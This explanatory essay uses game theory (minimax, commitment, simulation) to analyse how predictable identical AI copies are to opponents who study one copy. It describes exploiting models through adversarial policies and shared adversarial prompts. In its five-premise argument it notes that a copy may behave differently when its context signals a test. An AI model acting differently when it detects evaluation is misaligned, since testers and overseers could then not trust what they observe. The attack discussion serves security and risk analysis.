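# Predictability of identical AI copies to opponents who can study one of them

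## What copies of one AI share, and why that could be a weakness

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by running a neural network. The network's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Weights are data, so whoever holds them can load them onto as many machines as they can afford. Each running instance, or copy, has the same weights as the others but its own inputs and memory.

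Copies of one AI would have the same skills, much the same aims, and the same weak points. Writers on advanced AI often treat the ease of copying as a strength, because one capable model could staff a whole organization. But an opponent who gets hold of one copy and studies it may learn something that applies to all of them, whereas someone who wants to beat a thousand human rivals has a thousand people to learn about.

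### What copies share and where they differ

Besides weights, copies often share instructions and tools. A company that builds a customer-service agent gives every copy the same system prompt, instructions inserted before each conversation, and connects every copy to the same search engine or database. Unrelated companies may also use copies with the same weights, because few developers can afford to train a leading model. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), if current trends continue, a small number of similar models will probably power many AI agents, which would then share failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases.

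Copies differ mainly in their context, which is all the text the network receives as input when it produces the next word. This includes the system prompt, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of any tools the copy has used. For example, two copies might be given different documents, such as a contract and a broken computer program. Some systems also store notes between sessions and add them to the context later. Conversations don't usually change the weights, so a copy at the end of a long job differs from a fresh one only in the text it has accumulated.

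The weights determine a policy, which in game theory is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the context and the action is the text it produces. Instructions are part of the context, so two copies with different instructions may behave quite differently even though they have the same policy, just as a chess program plays different moves in different positions.

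### Sampling and temperature

The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of a word (Foster 2026, *Do Language Models Mix?*). The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. This random draw, called sampling, is the usual reason the same question can get different answers. If one copy draws an unlikely token early on, that token changes its context and may change everything that follows.

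A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 94 and 6 percent at 0.5, and about 67 and 33 percent at 2. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory identical contexts produce identical text.

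In practice, identical copies often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

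The cause was the load on the server. A server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the model's choice when two tokens score almost equally. Once the researchers had rewritten the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers came out the same. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. This kind of variation is therefore a side effect of the hardware and the traffic, and whoever runs the model can remove it.

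When an AI samples its actions at random, an opponent can know its policy, meaning the probability of each action, without knowing which action it will take next. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, give the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors using an internal random number generator, choosing each action with probability one third. Knowing this policy doesn't help an opponent, but one who could also predict the random numbers would win every game. Someone who studies one copy of a language model mostly learns its policy, because repeated runs show how often each response appears but not which will appear next. If the policy puts nearly all the probability on one action, though, knowing the policy is enough to predict the action almost every time.

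### Three kinds of access

How much an opponent can learn from a copy depends on what the opponent can do with it.

Black-box access means seeing only a model's answers, as a chatbot customer does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, ranks it as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but adds that anyone can query an AI system repeatedly and that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in use. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are too many possible inputs to try them all, so a tester must guess which ones are worth trying, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding failures that the usual tests miss.

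*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) uses "grey-box access" to mean running the network on any input without reading its weights. Its example is an attacker who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source program for the board game Go. This attacker can see the probability that the network gives to every possible move, while an ordinary player sees only the move it makes. Casper and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any limited view of a system's inner workings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the access of a company that deploys someone else's model and holds the prompts, logs and records of tool use. Unlike an outside customer, such a company knows the instructions under which its copies work.

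White-box access means being able to read and change a network's weights and internal activity. The developer has it, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals the weights of a closed one. Casper and colleagues explain that testers with this access can search for damaging inputs much more efficiently than by trial and error, using gradients, which measure how each small change in the input would shift the output. They can examine the network's internal activity, or train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. Developers also have the training data, the methods and the results of internal tests, which a thief who takes only the weights does not get. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access.

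All three kinds permit some rehearsal, but not equally. Rehearsal means running a copy in a constructed situation to learn how other copies will act in a real one. A customer rehearses under instructions that somebody else wrote, on a service whose operator may notice odd behaviour and close the account. A holder of the weights can write any instructions, restore the same starting point as often as needed and do it all in private.

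### The argument in five premises

The case for a weakness needs each of the following.

1. Copies share a policy. With the same weights, they respond to the same situation with the same probabilities.

2. An opponent can reach one copy, whether through a customer account, a download or a theft.

3. What the opponent learns from that copy holds for the rest. A shared policy does not guarantee this, because the copies that matter may have other instructions and other memories, and because a copy may behave differently when its context shows signs of a test. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, make the assumption openly: in their model the AI either does not find out that someone has simulated it or cannot react to the fact. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) supplies a reason why this might be so, which is that a simulation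 close enough to the AI's usual surroundings can leave it uncertain whether it is in one.

4. The knowledge pays. Foreseeing a rival's action is worth something only if it leads to a better reply than the one the opponent would have chosen anyway. In an experiment in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), an AI that trained against a frozen copy of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, meaning a copy whose weights stayed fixed, earned more and more at the model's expense.

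5. The copies cannot cheaply escape. They might randomize, or their owner might retrain them, vary their instructions or guard the weights. The premise is that such measures cost too much, or work too poorly, to cancel what the opponent has gained.

It follows that many copies are easier to defeat than equally many different opponents of the same ability.

Suppose it takes a month to find a reliable way of beating one opponent. Finding ways to beat a thousand unrelated opponents would then take a thousand months, while a thousand copies of one AI would take one month, plus the effort of applying the same method a thousand times. Adding copies makes the group more formidable, but it also increases what an opponent gains by studying one of them. A single copy could be much stronger than a single human and still have a flaw that an opponent needs to discover only once.

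All five premises have to hold, but most of them can hold to a degree. A trick that works on half the copies is less useful than one that works on all of them, but finding it may still take less work than studying a few hundred unrelated individuals. Whether copies can escape a flaw is also a matter of degree. If retraining removes the flaw after a month, the opponent has an advantage for that month, which may be plenty or useless depending on the contest.

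### The contrast with human opponents

A copy of a language model can start from the same context every time, and its reactions are evidence of how every other copy would react in that context. Nobody can restart a person this way. A smuggler who has learned how one border guard reacts to a bribe knows little about the next guard, and cannot repeat the test on the first guard under the same conditions because that guard remembers the earlier attempt.

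Differences between people also protect them as a group. Foster notes that in laboratory games where players ought to randomize, the combined choices of many human subjects often come close to the theoretical optimum, even though individual subjects depart from it. Their departures must therefore partly cancel out. An opponent who knows only the group's average can predict little from it and would need to learn each person's habits separately. Copies in the same situation all depart from the optimum in the same direction, so their departures don't cancel out.

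Groups of people can also be predictable. Armies drill soldiers to react alike, airline crews follow checklists, and call centre staff follow scripts. An enemy who captures an army's drill manual can roughly predict how the whole army will react in the situations the manual covers. Even people without common training can behave alike. In one game that Foster takes from an earlier study, players should in theory split evenly between two options, yet 96 percent of human subjects picked the option with the enlarged prize, and language models did about the same. An opponent can therefore rehearse against humans to some extent, but AI copies match each other more closely and are easier to test repeatedly.

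### Who has stated parts of the argument

Some of the relevant work predates today's language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered emulations, which are software models of particular human brains. He wrote that copies of one saved emulation would begin with the same motives, and that testers could check their loyalties by putting them through staged situations and inspecting their software. Shulman was concerned with trust rather than attack. He also saw that copies might change their values as their experiences diverged, so he proposed that they accept deletion after a limited time and be replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. That would keep the workforce loyal, but it would also keep every copy close to the one an enemy might have studied. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, about a society of emulations, does consider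 hostile use. Most emulations there fear "mind-theft", partly because it could expose their secrets.

Game theorists came to the subject by studying cooperation. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues observe that AI agents will be predictable in ways that traditional agents are not, since others may inspect their code or run a copy. They then ask when this predictability could help both sides.

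Security researchers have approached this as a problem of monoculture, in which many systems rely on one model and so share its flaws. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) rates the risk highest when all the agents in a system are instances of the same base model, because a single adversarial prompt can then trigger all of them at once. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when groups of models wrote and reviewed code, several types of security flaw became more common over successive rounds, even in code that the reviewing models had rated fit to deploy. Attackers could then exploit identical flaws at scale, including in unrelated codebases.

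Foster, whose experiments test whether language models can randomize, comes closest to stating the argument in full. He suggests that experience against one delegate could help an opponent exploit others that use the same model with similar prompts and configurations, and that wider adoption would give opponents more material to learn from. He leaves open whether the models' biases persist across deployments and whether adaptive opponents would learn to exploit them.

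## When it costs a player to be predictable

The fourth premise, that knowing a player's move in advance helps the opponent, is true in some games and false in others. It can be either in matching pennies, a very simple game. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then uncover the coins at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other, the mismatcher, if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

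Suppose the mismatcher shows heads with probability p, and the matcher knows p. If the matcher shows heads, it wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p, for an average gain of 2p − 1 per round. If it shows tails, its average gain is 1 − 2p. The matcher will pick whichever is positive, so the mismatcher loses an average of |2p − 1|, the absolute value of 2p − 1, per round. A mismatcher who always shows heads loses the whole stake every round, and one who shows heads 60 percent of the time loses an average of 0.2. If p is exactly one half, both choices gain nothing on average, so knowing p doesn't help the matcher.

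A plan such as "heads with probability 0.6" is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. The matcher's best response, the policy that earns the most against the other side's policy, is to show heads every time. Randomizing wouldn't earn the matcher more here, but it can protect a player by leaving an opponent without a good reply.

### The minimax theorem

Many games are less symmetrical than matching pennies, where the safe mixture is one half. Von Neumann (1928) proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* that a safe mixture still exists in every two-player zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many strategies. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

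*John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) traces von Neumann's reasoning. He first supposed, against the rules of the game, that the second player knew what the first had chosen. The second player would then pick the most damaging reply, so the first player should choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The payoff the first player can secure this way is the "max min". If the second player has to reveal a choice instead, the first player wins the "min max", which is at least as large. In matching pennies the max min is −1 and the min max is +1, because whoever reveals a choice loses.

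Von Neumann then let the players choose probabilities instead of actions. Each player would set the probabilities, then draw a number from an urn filled in those proportions and act on it. Revealing a strategy now meant revealing the probabilities, with the draw still to come. Let x and y be the two players' mixed strategies, and h(x, y) the first player's average winnings. The theorem states that

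max over x of [min over y of h(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of h(x, y)] = v.

The number v is the value of the game. Each player has at least one mixed strategy, called a minimax strategy, that guarantees a result no worse than v whatever the other player does. A player who uses one can announce its probabilities in advance without losing anything.

This gives a way to measure how much a predictable policy costs. The exploitability of a policy x is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent earns against it:

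exploitability of x = v − [min over y of h(x, y)].

In matching pennies, v is zero, so the formula gives |2p − 1| again. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each has an exploitability of 0.1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 40 percent of rounds and loses 30 percent. Only minimax strategies have an exploitability of zero.

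Von Neumann returned to the subject with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They used matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors to discuss the danger of an opponent finding out a player's strategy. They argued that choosing at random protects a player because an opponent can't find out a choice that the player doesn't yet know. In *Randomization of threats and promises*, Schelling (1959) distinguished between an adversary working out how the player will reach a decision and noticing regularities in what the player does. An opponent with a copy of an AI can try both, by asking the copy to reason through the situation and by running it many times.

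### Knowing the probabilities and knowing the draw

The rock-paper-scissors robot from the previous section chooses each action with equal probability. An opponent who knows this policy can't exploit it, but one who can foresee the robot's draw, the action it actually takes, can. The table gives the opponent's average winnings per round against three policies, with a stake of 1 per round.

| Policy | Opponent knows nothing and plays minimax | Opponent knows the probabilities | Opponent knows the draw |
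|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock 40%, paper 30%, scissors 30% | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The timing of the random choice matters too. Kovařík and colleagues compare the robot with a different arrangement, in which its owner picks at random among three robots that can each play only one action. The overall odds are still one third each, but because the choice is made before the opponent simulates the chosen robot, the opponent will see, for example, that it always plays rock, and will win every time. An AI developer who chose a model's behavior at random once before release, and then ran copies that always acted the same way, would have this problem with anyone who could examine a copy.

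To be safe, a player therefore needs private randomness, meaning random bits that the opponent cannot foresee. Even partial foresight hurts the player. In matching pennies, an opponent who guesses the draw correctly with probability q, whichever side comes up, wins an average of 2q − 1 per round. If the opponent can guess the output of a player's random number generator 55 percent of the time, the player loses an average of 0.1 per round, even if the generator produces heads and tails equally often in the long run.

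### What a coin is worth against Death

Death in Damascus, a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, is a version of matching pennies with higher stakes. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death is waiting in the city where he predicted you would be, and his predictions are almost always right. Any decision seems to defeat itself. As the article *Death in Damascus* explains, if you see yourself deciding to stay, you know that staying will be fatal and that you would be safe in Aleppo, but if you see yourself fleeing to Aleppo, you conclude that Death is there.

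Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds the option of paying a small fee to let a coin toss decide where you go. Death can't predict how the coin will land. He may well have predicted that you would take this option, but then he knows only your policy.

A later commentary, also called *Dicing with death*, counts survival as 10 and death as 0. If the fee is d, tossing the coin is worth 5 − d on average, while choosing a city yourself is worth about 0. You should therefore be willing to pay almost 5, half of what your life is worth to you. The coin is worth less against a worse predictor. If Death is right with probability q, choosing for yourself is worth 10(1 − q), so the most you should pay is 10q − 5. That is 1 if he is right 60 percent of the time, and 0 if he is only guessing.

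Ahmed meant the case as an objection to causal decision theory, under which you choose an act for its effects and treat everything it can't affect as fixed. Death is already in one city or the other. If you are completely undecided, you might think each equally likely, and going to either would then give you a 50 percent chance of survival for free. The coin gives you the same chance but costs money, so under causal decision theory it seems you shouldn't pay for it. Under evidential decision theory, your choice counts as evidence of what Death predicted, and you should pay.

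The commentary partly defends causal decision theory. Someone who remains undecided still ends up in one of the cities, so something must break the tie, and that process also looks random to the person deciding. Whether it works as well as a coin toss depends on what Death can foresee. The table shows the average result in each case.

| What Death can foresee | Staying undecided, without the coin | Following evidential decision theory |
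|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin but not the tie-break | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection depends on the third row. The commentary concedes that causal decision theory is in an awkward position there, because no decision is stable. If you were certain you would toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo would look slightly better because it saves the fee. Philosophers still disagree about what this means. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts the counterexample and uses it to motivate a rival theory, while Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends the causal view.

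The dispute is about which theory gives the right advice, not about the payoffs in the table. A coin is valuable when the opponent can predict the player's other ways of choosing, but it adds nothing if the player already has a source of randomness that the opponent can't predict. In a language model, the tie-break is the sampling step, so a copy's predictability depends on whether an opponent can reproduce the random numbers used in that step.

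### How quickly an opponent can learn a bias

An opponent who can't look up a player's probabilities has to estimate them from what the player does. When the probability of heads, p, is near one half, the share of heads in n rounds has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points after 100 rounds. Sixty heads in 100 rounds is therefore two standard errors above the 50 expected from a fair coin. A fair coin gives a result at least that far from 50, in either direction, only about one time in twenty.

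By this standard, the number of observations needed to detect a bias is roughly one divided by the square of its size. Smaller biases therefore take much longer to find, and they are worth less to an opponent who finds them.

| Share of heads | Observations needed | Loss per round to an informed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 100 | 0.20 |
| 55% | about 400 | 0.10 |
| 51% | about 10,000 | 0.02 |

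These numbers are a rule of thumb. A player who shows heads 60 percent of the time has only a little more than a 50 percent chance of showing at least 60 heads in 100 rounds, and an opponent who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias needs nearly 200 rounds. Foster collected 120 answers per decision problem from some of the language models he tested, and reports a margin of error of about nine percentage points when the choice probability is one half.

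But an opponent can act before being confident. Suppose a player picks one side 60 percent of the time. An opponent who watches 25 rounds and then bets on whichever side came up more often will bet the right way about 85 percent of the time. If the player actually picks both sides equally often, the bet loses nothing on average. The main risk is that the player notices and switches to a strategy that exploits the opponent.

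An opponent can combine observations from different copies of an AI. If 100 copies are in the same situation and each makes its own random draw, one round against each is as informative as 100 rounds against one. The opponent could then use the result against a copy they had never met. If all the copies acted on a single shared draw, the 100 observations would count as one.

An opponent might instead face 100 unrelated people, half of whom show heads 60 percent of the time and half of whom show tails 60 percent of the time. One round against each would produce about 50 heads, which looks like perfect randomization. To exploit them all, the opponent would need about 100 rounds with each person, or 10,000 in total, whereas 100 rounds would be enough against copies.

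The owner of the copies could try to imitate this variety by giving them different instructions. Suppose one set of instructions makes half the copies favor heads, and another makes the rest favor tails. The pooled record will look fair until the opponent works out which copies have which instructions. After that, the opponent needs about 100 observations of each group, or 200 in total. Two sets of instructions give much less protection than 100 different people.

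Most real contests have many situations, and a player may have a different bias in each one. If a contest had 1,000 situations with unrelated biases, an opponent would need about 100,000 observations to learn them all by this method. One human player is unlikely to supply that many, but a large population of copies in daily use could. An opponent who has a copy could also generate the observations by practicing against it.

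An opponent with grey-box access may not need to sample. If a model answers with a single token, one run of the network shows the probability of each answer. This doesn't work as easily for a model that reasons at length before it answers, because its answer depends on the reasoning it happens to produce. The opponent would have to run it repeatedly and count the answers.

Pooling also helps the defender. An opponent who exploits a 60 percent bias wins 0.2 per round on average, or 20 over 100 rounds. Chance alone would typically produce a gain or loss of about 10. An owner who pools the results of all the copies can therefore detect the losses about as quickly as the opponent detected the bias. Copies that keep no shared records would each have data from only their own few rounds.

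### How well people randomize

People are the natural comparison, and they aren't especially good at being unpredictable in the laboratory. In *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games* (O'Neill, 1987), 25 pairs of people played a card game for 105 rounds. Each player had an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both played one card at the same time. The first player won if both played jokers, or if neither did and their cards were different. Otherwise the second player won. The minimax strategy for both players is to play the joker 40 percent of the time and each other card 20 percent of the time, in which case the first player wins 40 percent of rounds on average.

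On average, the players' choices and win rates were almost exactly what the theory predicts. But individual players differed too much from one another for all of them to have been following the minimax strategy.

Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalyzed O'Neill's data and found less support for minimax than he had. Players' choices depended on their own earlier choices and, in several cases, on their opponents' earlier choices. Their play did not move closer to minimax as they gained experience. Brown and Rosenthal interpret this to mean that the players didn't believe their opponents were playing minimax either.

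A player with perfect overall frequencies can still be exploited if its moves follow a pattern over time. Suppose a player of matching pennies shows heads half the time but switches sides after 60 percent of rounds. An opponent who counts only heads and tails will find nothing to exploit, but one who always bets on a switch will be right 60 percent of the time and win an average of 0.2 per round, as much as against a player who shows heads 60 percent of the time.

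Still, an opponent in O'Neill's experiment would have had trouble using any of this. A session of 105 rounds is barely long enough to detect a ten-percentage-point bias in a single two-way choice, and the next person would have had different habits.

Professional athletes do better. In tennis, a server can aim at the receiver's forehand or backhand, and the receiver tries to guess which. If both play minimax, the server should win equally often with either serve, since otherwise the server could win more points by using the more successful one more often. Mark Walker and John Wooders tested this in 2001 on every point of ten professional matches, which they divided into 40 simple games. The win rates were consistent with the theory, although the servers changed direction somewhat too often for their choices to be random.

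*Nash at Wimbledon* repeated the exercise with half a million serves. The men's win rates fitted the theory well, and the women's somewhat less well. For women, 44.9 percent of the estimated distribution of p-values was below 0.05 on first serves and 16.0 percent on second serves, compared with the 5 percent expected under perfect minimax play. The women did depart from minimax, but their play, over 150,000 serves, was still far closer to the theory than that of laboratory subjects, including O'Neill's.

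The best results come from soccer. In *Professionals play minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied penalty kicks in professional games and found that players' success rates were statistically identical whichever option they chose. He also found no sign that their choices depended on earlier ones, and reports that the tests were powerful enough to have detected other kinds of play.

Serves and penalties are narrow tasks that professionals repeat for years against opponents who study them. The findings suggest that people can learn to randomize well in a particular contest when being predictable puts them at a disadvantage, but not that experienced people are unpredictable in general.

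### What unpredictability cannot do

A minimax strategy guarantees a player the value of the game, but it will earn no more than that against a competent opponent and may earn no more against an incompetent one. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, though playing paper would win every round. Kjeldsen notes that critics have called the minimax solution too defensive for this reason. To win more, a player has to depart from it and risk being exploited.

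A game can be unfavorable even to a player who randomizes optimally. *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* works through a game in which one player has five possible actions. This player's best plan is to use only three of them, with probabilities of one fifth, three fifths and one fifth. The plan limits the average loss to 9/5 per round whatever the opponent does, but a good opponent can still win that much. To do better against such an opponent, the player would need better actions to choose from, since better secrecy or a better random number generator wouldn't help.

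Choosing more randomly can make a player lose more often. If the second player in O'Neill's game plays all four cards equally often, their choices are as unpredictable as possible, but the first player can then win half of the rounds instead of 40 percent by never playing the joker. The probabilities that protect a player depend on the game's payoffs.

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position and take turns, so a perfect player could publish its move for every position in advance and an opponent who read the list would gain nothing. If somebody finds a reliable way to beat a predictable Go program, the program must be making mistakes, and its predictability makes them easier to find and exploit again. Adding randomness might make a particular winning sequence harder to repeat, but the program would sometimes have to play moves it rates as worse, and it would still have the flaws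 that cause its mistakes.

All of this assumes two players with directly opposed interests. *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* points out that the argument for minimax breaks down when there are more players or the game is not zero-sum, because the other side may not be trying to minimize one's winnings. When interests partly overlap, a player may even gain from commitment, which means binding oneself to a strategy that the other side can see before it acts.

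## When it helps a player to be inspected

A threat or a promise works only if the other side believes it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. He says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, since the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so his claim is now true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet.

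The bet works only if the seller sees it. A buyer who binds himself in secret gives up flexibility and gains nothing. The tactic can also fail if the seller pays the third party to cancel the bet, or if the seller has already made a binding promise not to sell below $19,000. In the second case, there is no sale.

Schelling points out that a negotiator can also send an agent whose instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side. An AI copy with fixed weights and a fixed system prompt could be such an agent if the other side could examine both. He adds that someone conducting many similar negotiations can refuse a concession by saying that everyone else would want it too. People often use this as an excuse, but it would be close to the truth for copies with the same policy and instructions, because a customer who finds an argument that wins a discount from one copy can expect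 it to work on the others.

### Leaders and followers

Game theorists study commitment with the leader-follower model, also called the Stackelberg model. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and plays its best response. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses this small game, in which the leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
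|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two choose at the same time, Up gives the leader one more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects Up and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the leader can visibly bind itself to Down, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 2. Only announcing Down wouldn't work, because the follower knows that if it played Right, the leader would want to switch to Up and get 3.

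The leader can do better still with a mixed strategy. If it commits to Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49, the follower earns 0.51 on average from Right and 0.49 from Left, so it plays Right. The leader's average is then 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, and it can get as close as it likes to 2.5 by moving the probabilities toward one half. The follower's average drops from 1 to about 0.5.

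The leader gains here from showing its probabilities, but it must keep the draw private. A follower who could foresee the draw would play Left whenever the draw was Up, and the leader's average payoff would fall to 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 2 = 1.51, less than the 2 it could get by committing to Down.

The leader's gain in this example is one case of a general rule. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing only its own. Suppose the leader commits to its strategy from any Nash equilibrium of the game in which both sides move at once. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response, so if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the leader does at least as well as in that equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extended the result to followers who break ties in other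 ways. The leader may then face a range of payoffs, but that range is still at least as good as the range of its equilibrium payoffs. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best commitment efficiently.

The rule applies only to the best commitment. Someone who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors, for example, will lose. In a zero-sum game the best commitment is a minimax strategy, so showing it neither helps nor hurts.

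Committing to a mixture can also be fragile. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that in almost all games where the best commitment is mixed, the follower has another reply that is equally good for itself and worse for the leader. In Conitzer's game, committing to exactly 50/50 leaves the follower indifferent, and the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5 if the follower plays Left. Moving to 51/49 breaks the tie, but the follower still loses only 0.02 by playing Left, so a careless follower might still play it. At 60/40 the follower would lose 0.2 by making the same mistake, which makes its reply more dependable, and the leader would still average 2.4 if the follower avoids the mistake.

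Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study leaders who can commit only partly, by promising to stay within certain sets of actions without promising a particular one. Under some arrangements of this kind, the leader may end up with less than its worst payoff from moving at the same time as the follower.

### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used the leader-follower model to plan patrols. They had too few officers to watch every road and terminal at all times, and an attacker who studied a fixed schedule could plan around it. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that chooses the schedule at random. The police began using it for vehicle checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols that November.

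The program treats the police as the leader. It assumes attackers know the probability of a checkpoint on each road but not where the checkpoints will be on a given day. It allows for several types of attacker, from petty criminals to terrorists, without assuming the police know which type they face.

The program gives more weight to places where an attack would do more harm. Suppose the police can guard one of two roads. An unguarded attack does 3 units of damage on the main road and 1 on the side road, and an attack on a guarded road does none. If the police toss a fair coin, an attacker who knows this will choose the main road and do 1.5 units of damage on average. That is worse than always guarding the main road, which would limit the damage to 1. If the police guard the main road three quarters of the time, an attack on either road does 0.75 units of damage on average, so knowing the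 odds doesn't help the attacker.

The day's schedule must still stay secret, because an attacker who saw it would go to whichever road was empty, and the average loss under the three-quarters plan would double to 1.5.

The police may not know whether anyone has been watching. Conitzer cites a result by Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues which shows that, under a mild assumption, the defender's best commitment in this type of game is also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who has seen nothing. The police can therefore use the same odds either way. ARMOR is guaranteed to make the best use of a given number of officers only if the model's estimates of harm are right, and Pita and colleagues say that even the best use does not amount to perfect security.

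### Paying to examine a robot

Unlike an attacker who studies patrols to defeat them, a customer might study an AI to decide whether to hire it. Kovařík and colleagues describe such a case in their 2024 paper. Bob's robot, acting for him, asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she does, the money will earn a $40,000 profit. The robot can then repay her and split the profit equally, or keep both the loan and the profit. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

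| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once Alice trusts the robot, Bob earns more if it defects. Alice knows this and walks out, so both get nothing even though both would prefer 20 each.

Now suppose Bob lets Alice examine the robot before she decides, and examining it lowers her payoff by 2. The outcome depends on whether she learns the robot's exact action or only the probability of each action.

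In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues assume that she learns the exact action. Alice can then trust blindly, walk out, or pay to look and trust only if the robot is going to cooperate. If the robot defects with probability d, her average payoffs are:

trusting blindly: 20(1 − d) − 100d = 20 − 120d

looking first: 20(1 − d) − 2 = 18 − 20d.

These are equal when d is 2 percent. If the robot defected less often than that, Alice would stop looking and Bob would be tempted to make it defect more. If it defected more often, she would always look, and Bob would gain nothing from defection. Bob gets 20 whenever the robot cooperates. When it defects, he gets 100 if Alice hasn't looked and nothing if she has, so he is indifferent between the two when she looks 80 percent of the time.

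In this equilibrium Alice averages 17.6 and Bob 20, whereas both get 0 when she can't look. If looking reduced Alice's payoff by 1 instead of 2, the robot would defect less often, only 1 percent of the time. Alice would still look 80 percent of the time, because her rate of looking depends on Bob's incentive to defect, which wouldn't change.

The bad outcome also remains possible. If Alice expects the robot to defect at least 90 percent of the time, looking isn't worth 2, so she walks out.

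The 2023 paper proves a general version for games in which trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any equilibrium if Bob could visibly commit to one action. Subject to a technical condition about ties, every such game gains an equilibrium that is better for both players if inspecting Bob reduces the other player's payoff by a small enough amount.

### Why seeing only the probabilities can fail

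In the 2024 paper, Alice instead learns how likely the robot is to cooperate but can't predict the result of its random draw. This better describes someone who studies one copy of a language model to predict another, as long as each copy samples its answers separately.

If the robot cooperates with probability c, Alice's average payoff from trusting it is 20c − 100(1 − c) = 120c − 100. This is zero when c is 100/120, or about 83.3 percent (the paper prints 83.5). Bob's average payoff when she trusts the robot is 20c + 100(1 − c) = 100 − 80c, which rises as the robot cooperates less often.

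| Robot's cooperation rate | Alice's average if she trusts | Bob's average if she trusts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2 | 32 |
| 83.3% | 0 | 33.3 |
| 80% | −4 | 36 |

Suppose Bob is about to submit a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, since Alice won't turn down a deal worth 18.8 because of a 1 percent risk. By the same reasoning, he can lower the rate to 85 percent, where she earns just enough to cover the cost of inspecting the robot. But she pays that cost before deciding whether to trust the robot and can't get it back, so Bob can go down to 83.3 percent, where trusting is worth nothing to her.

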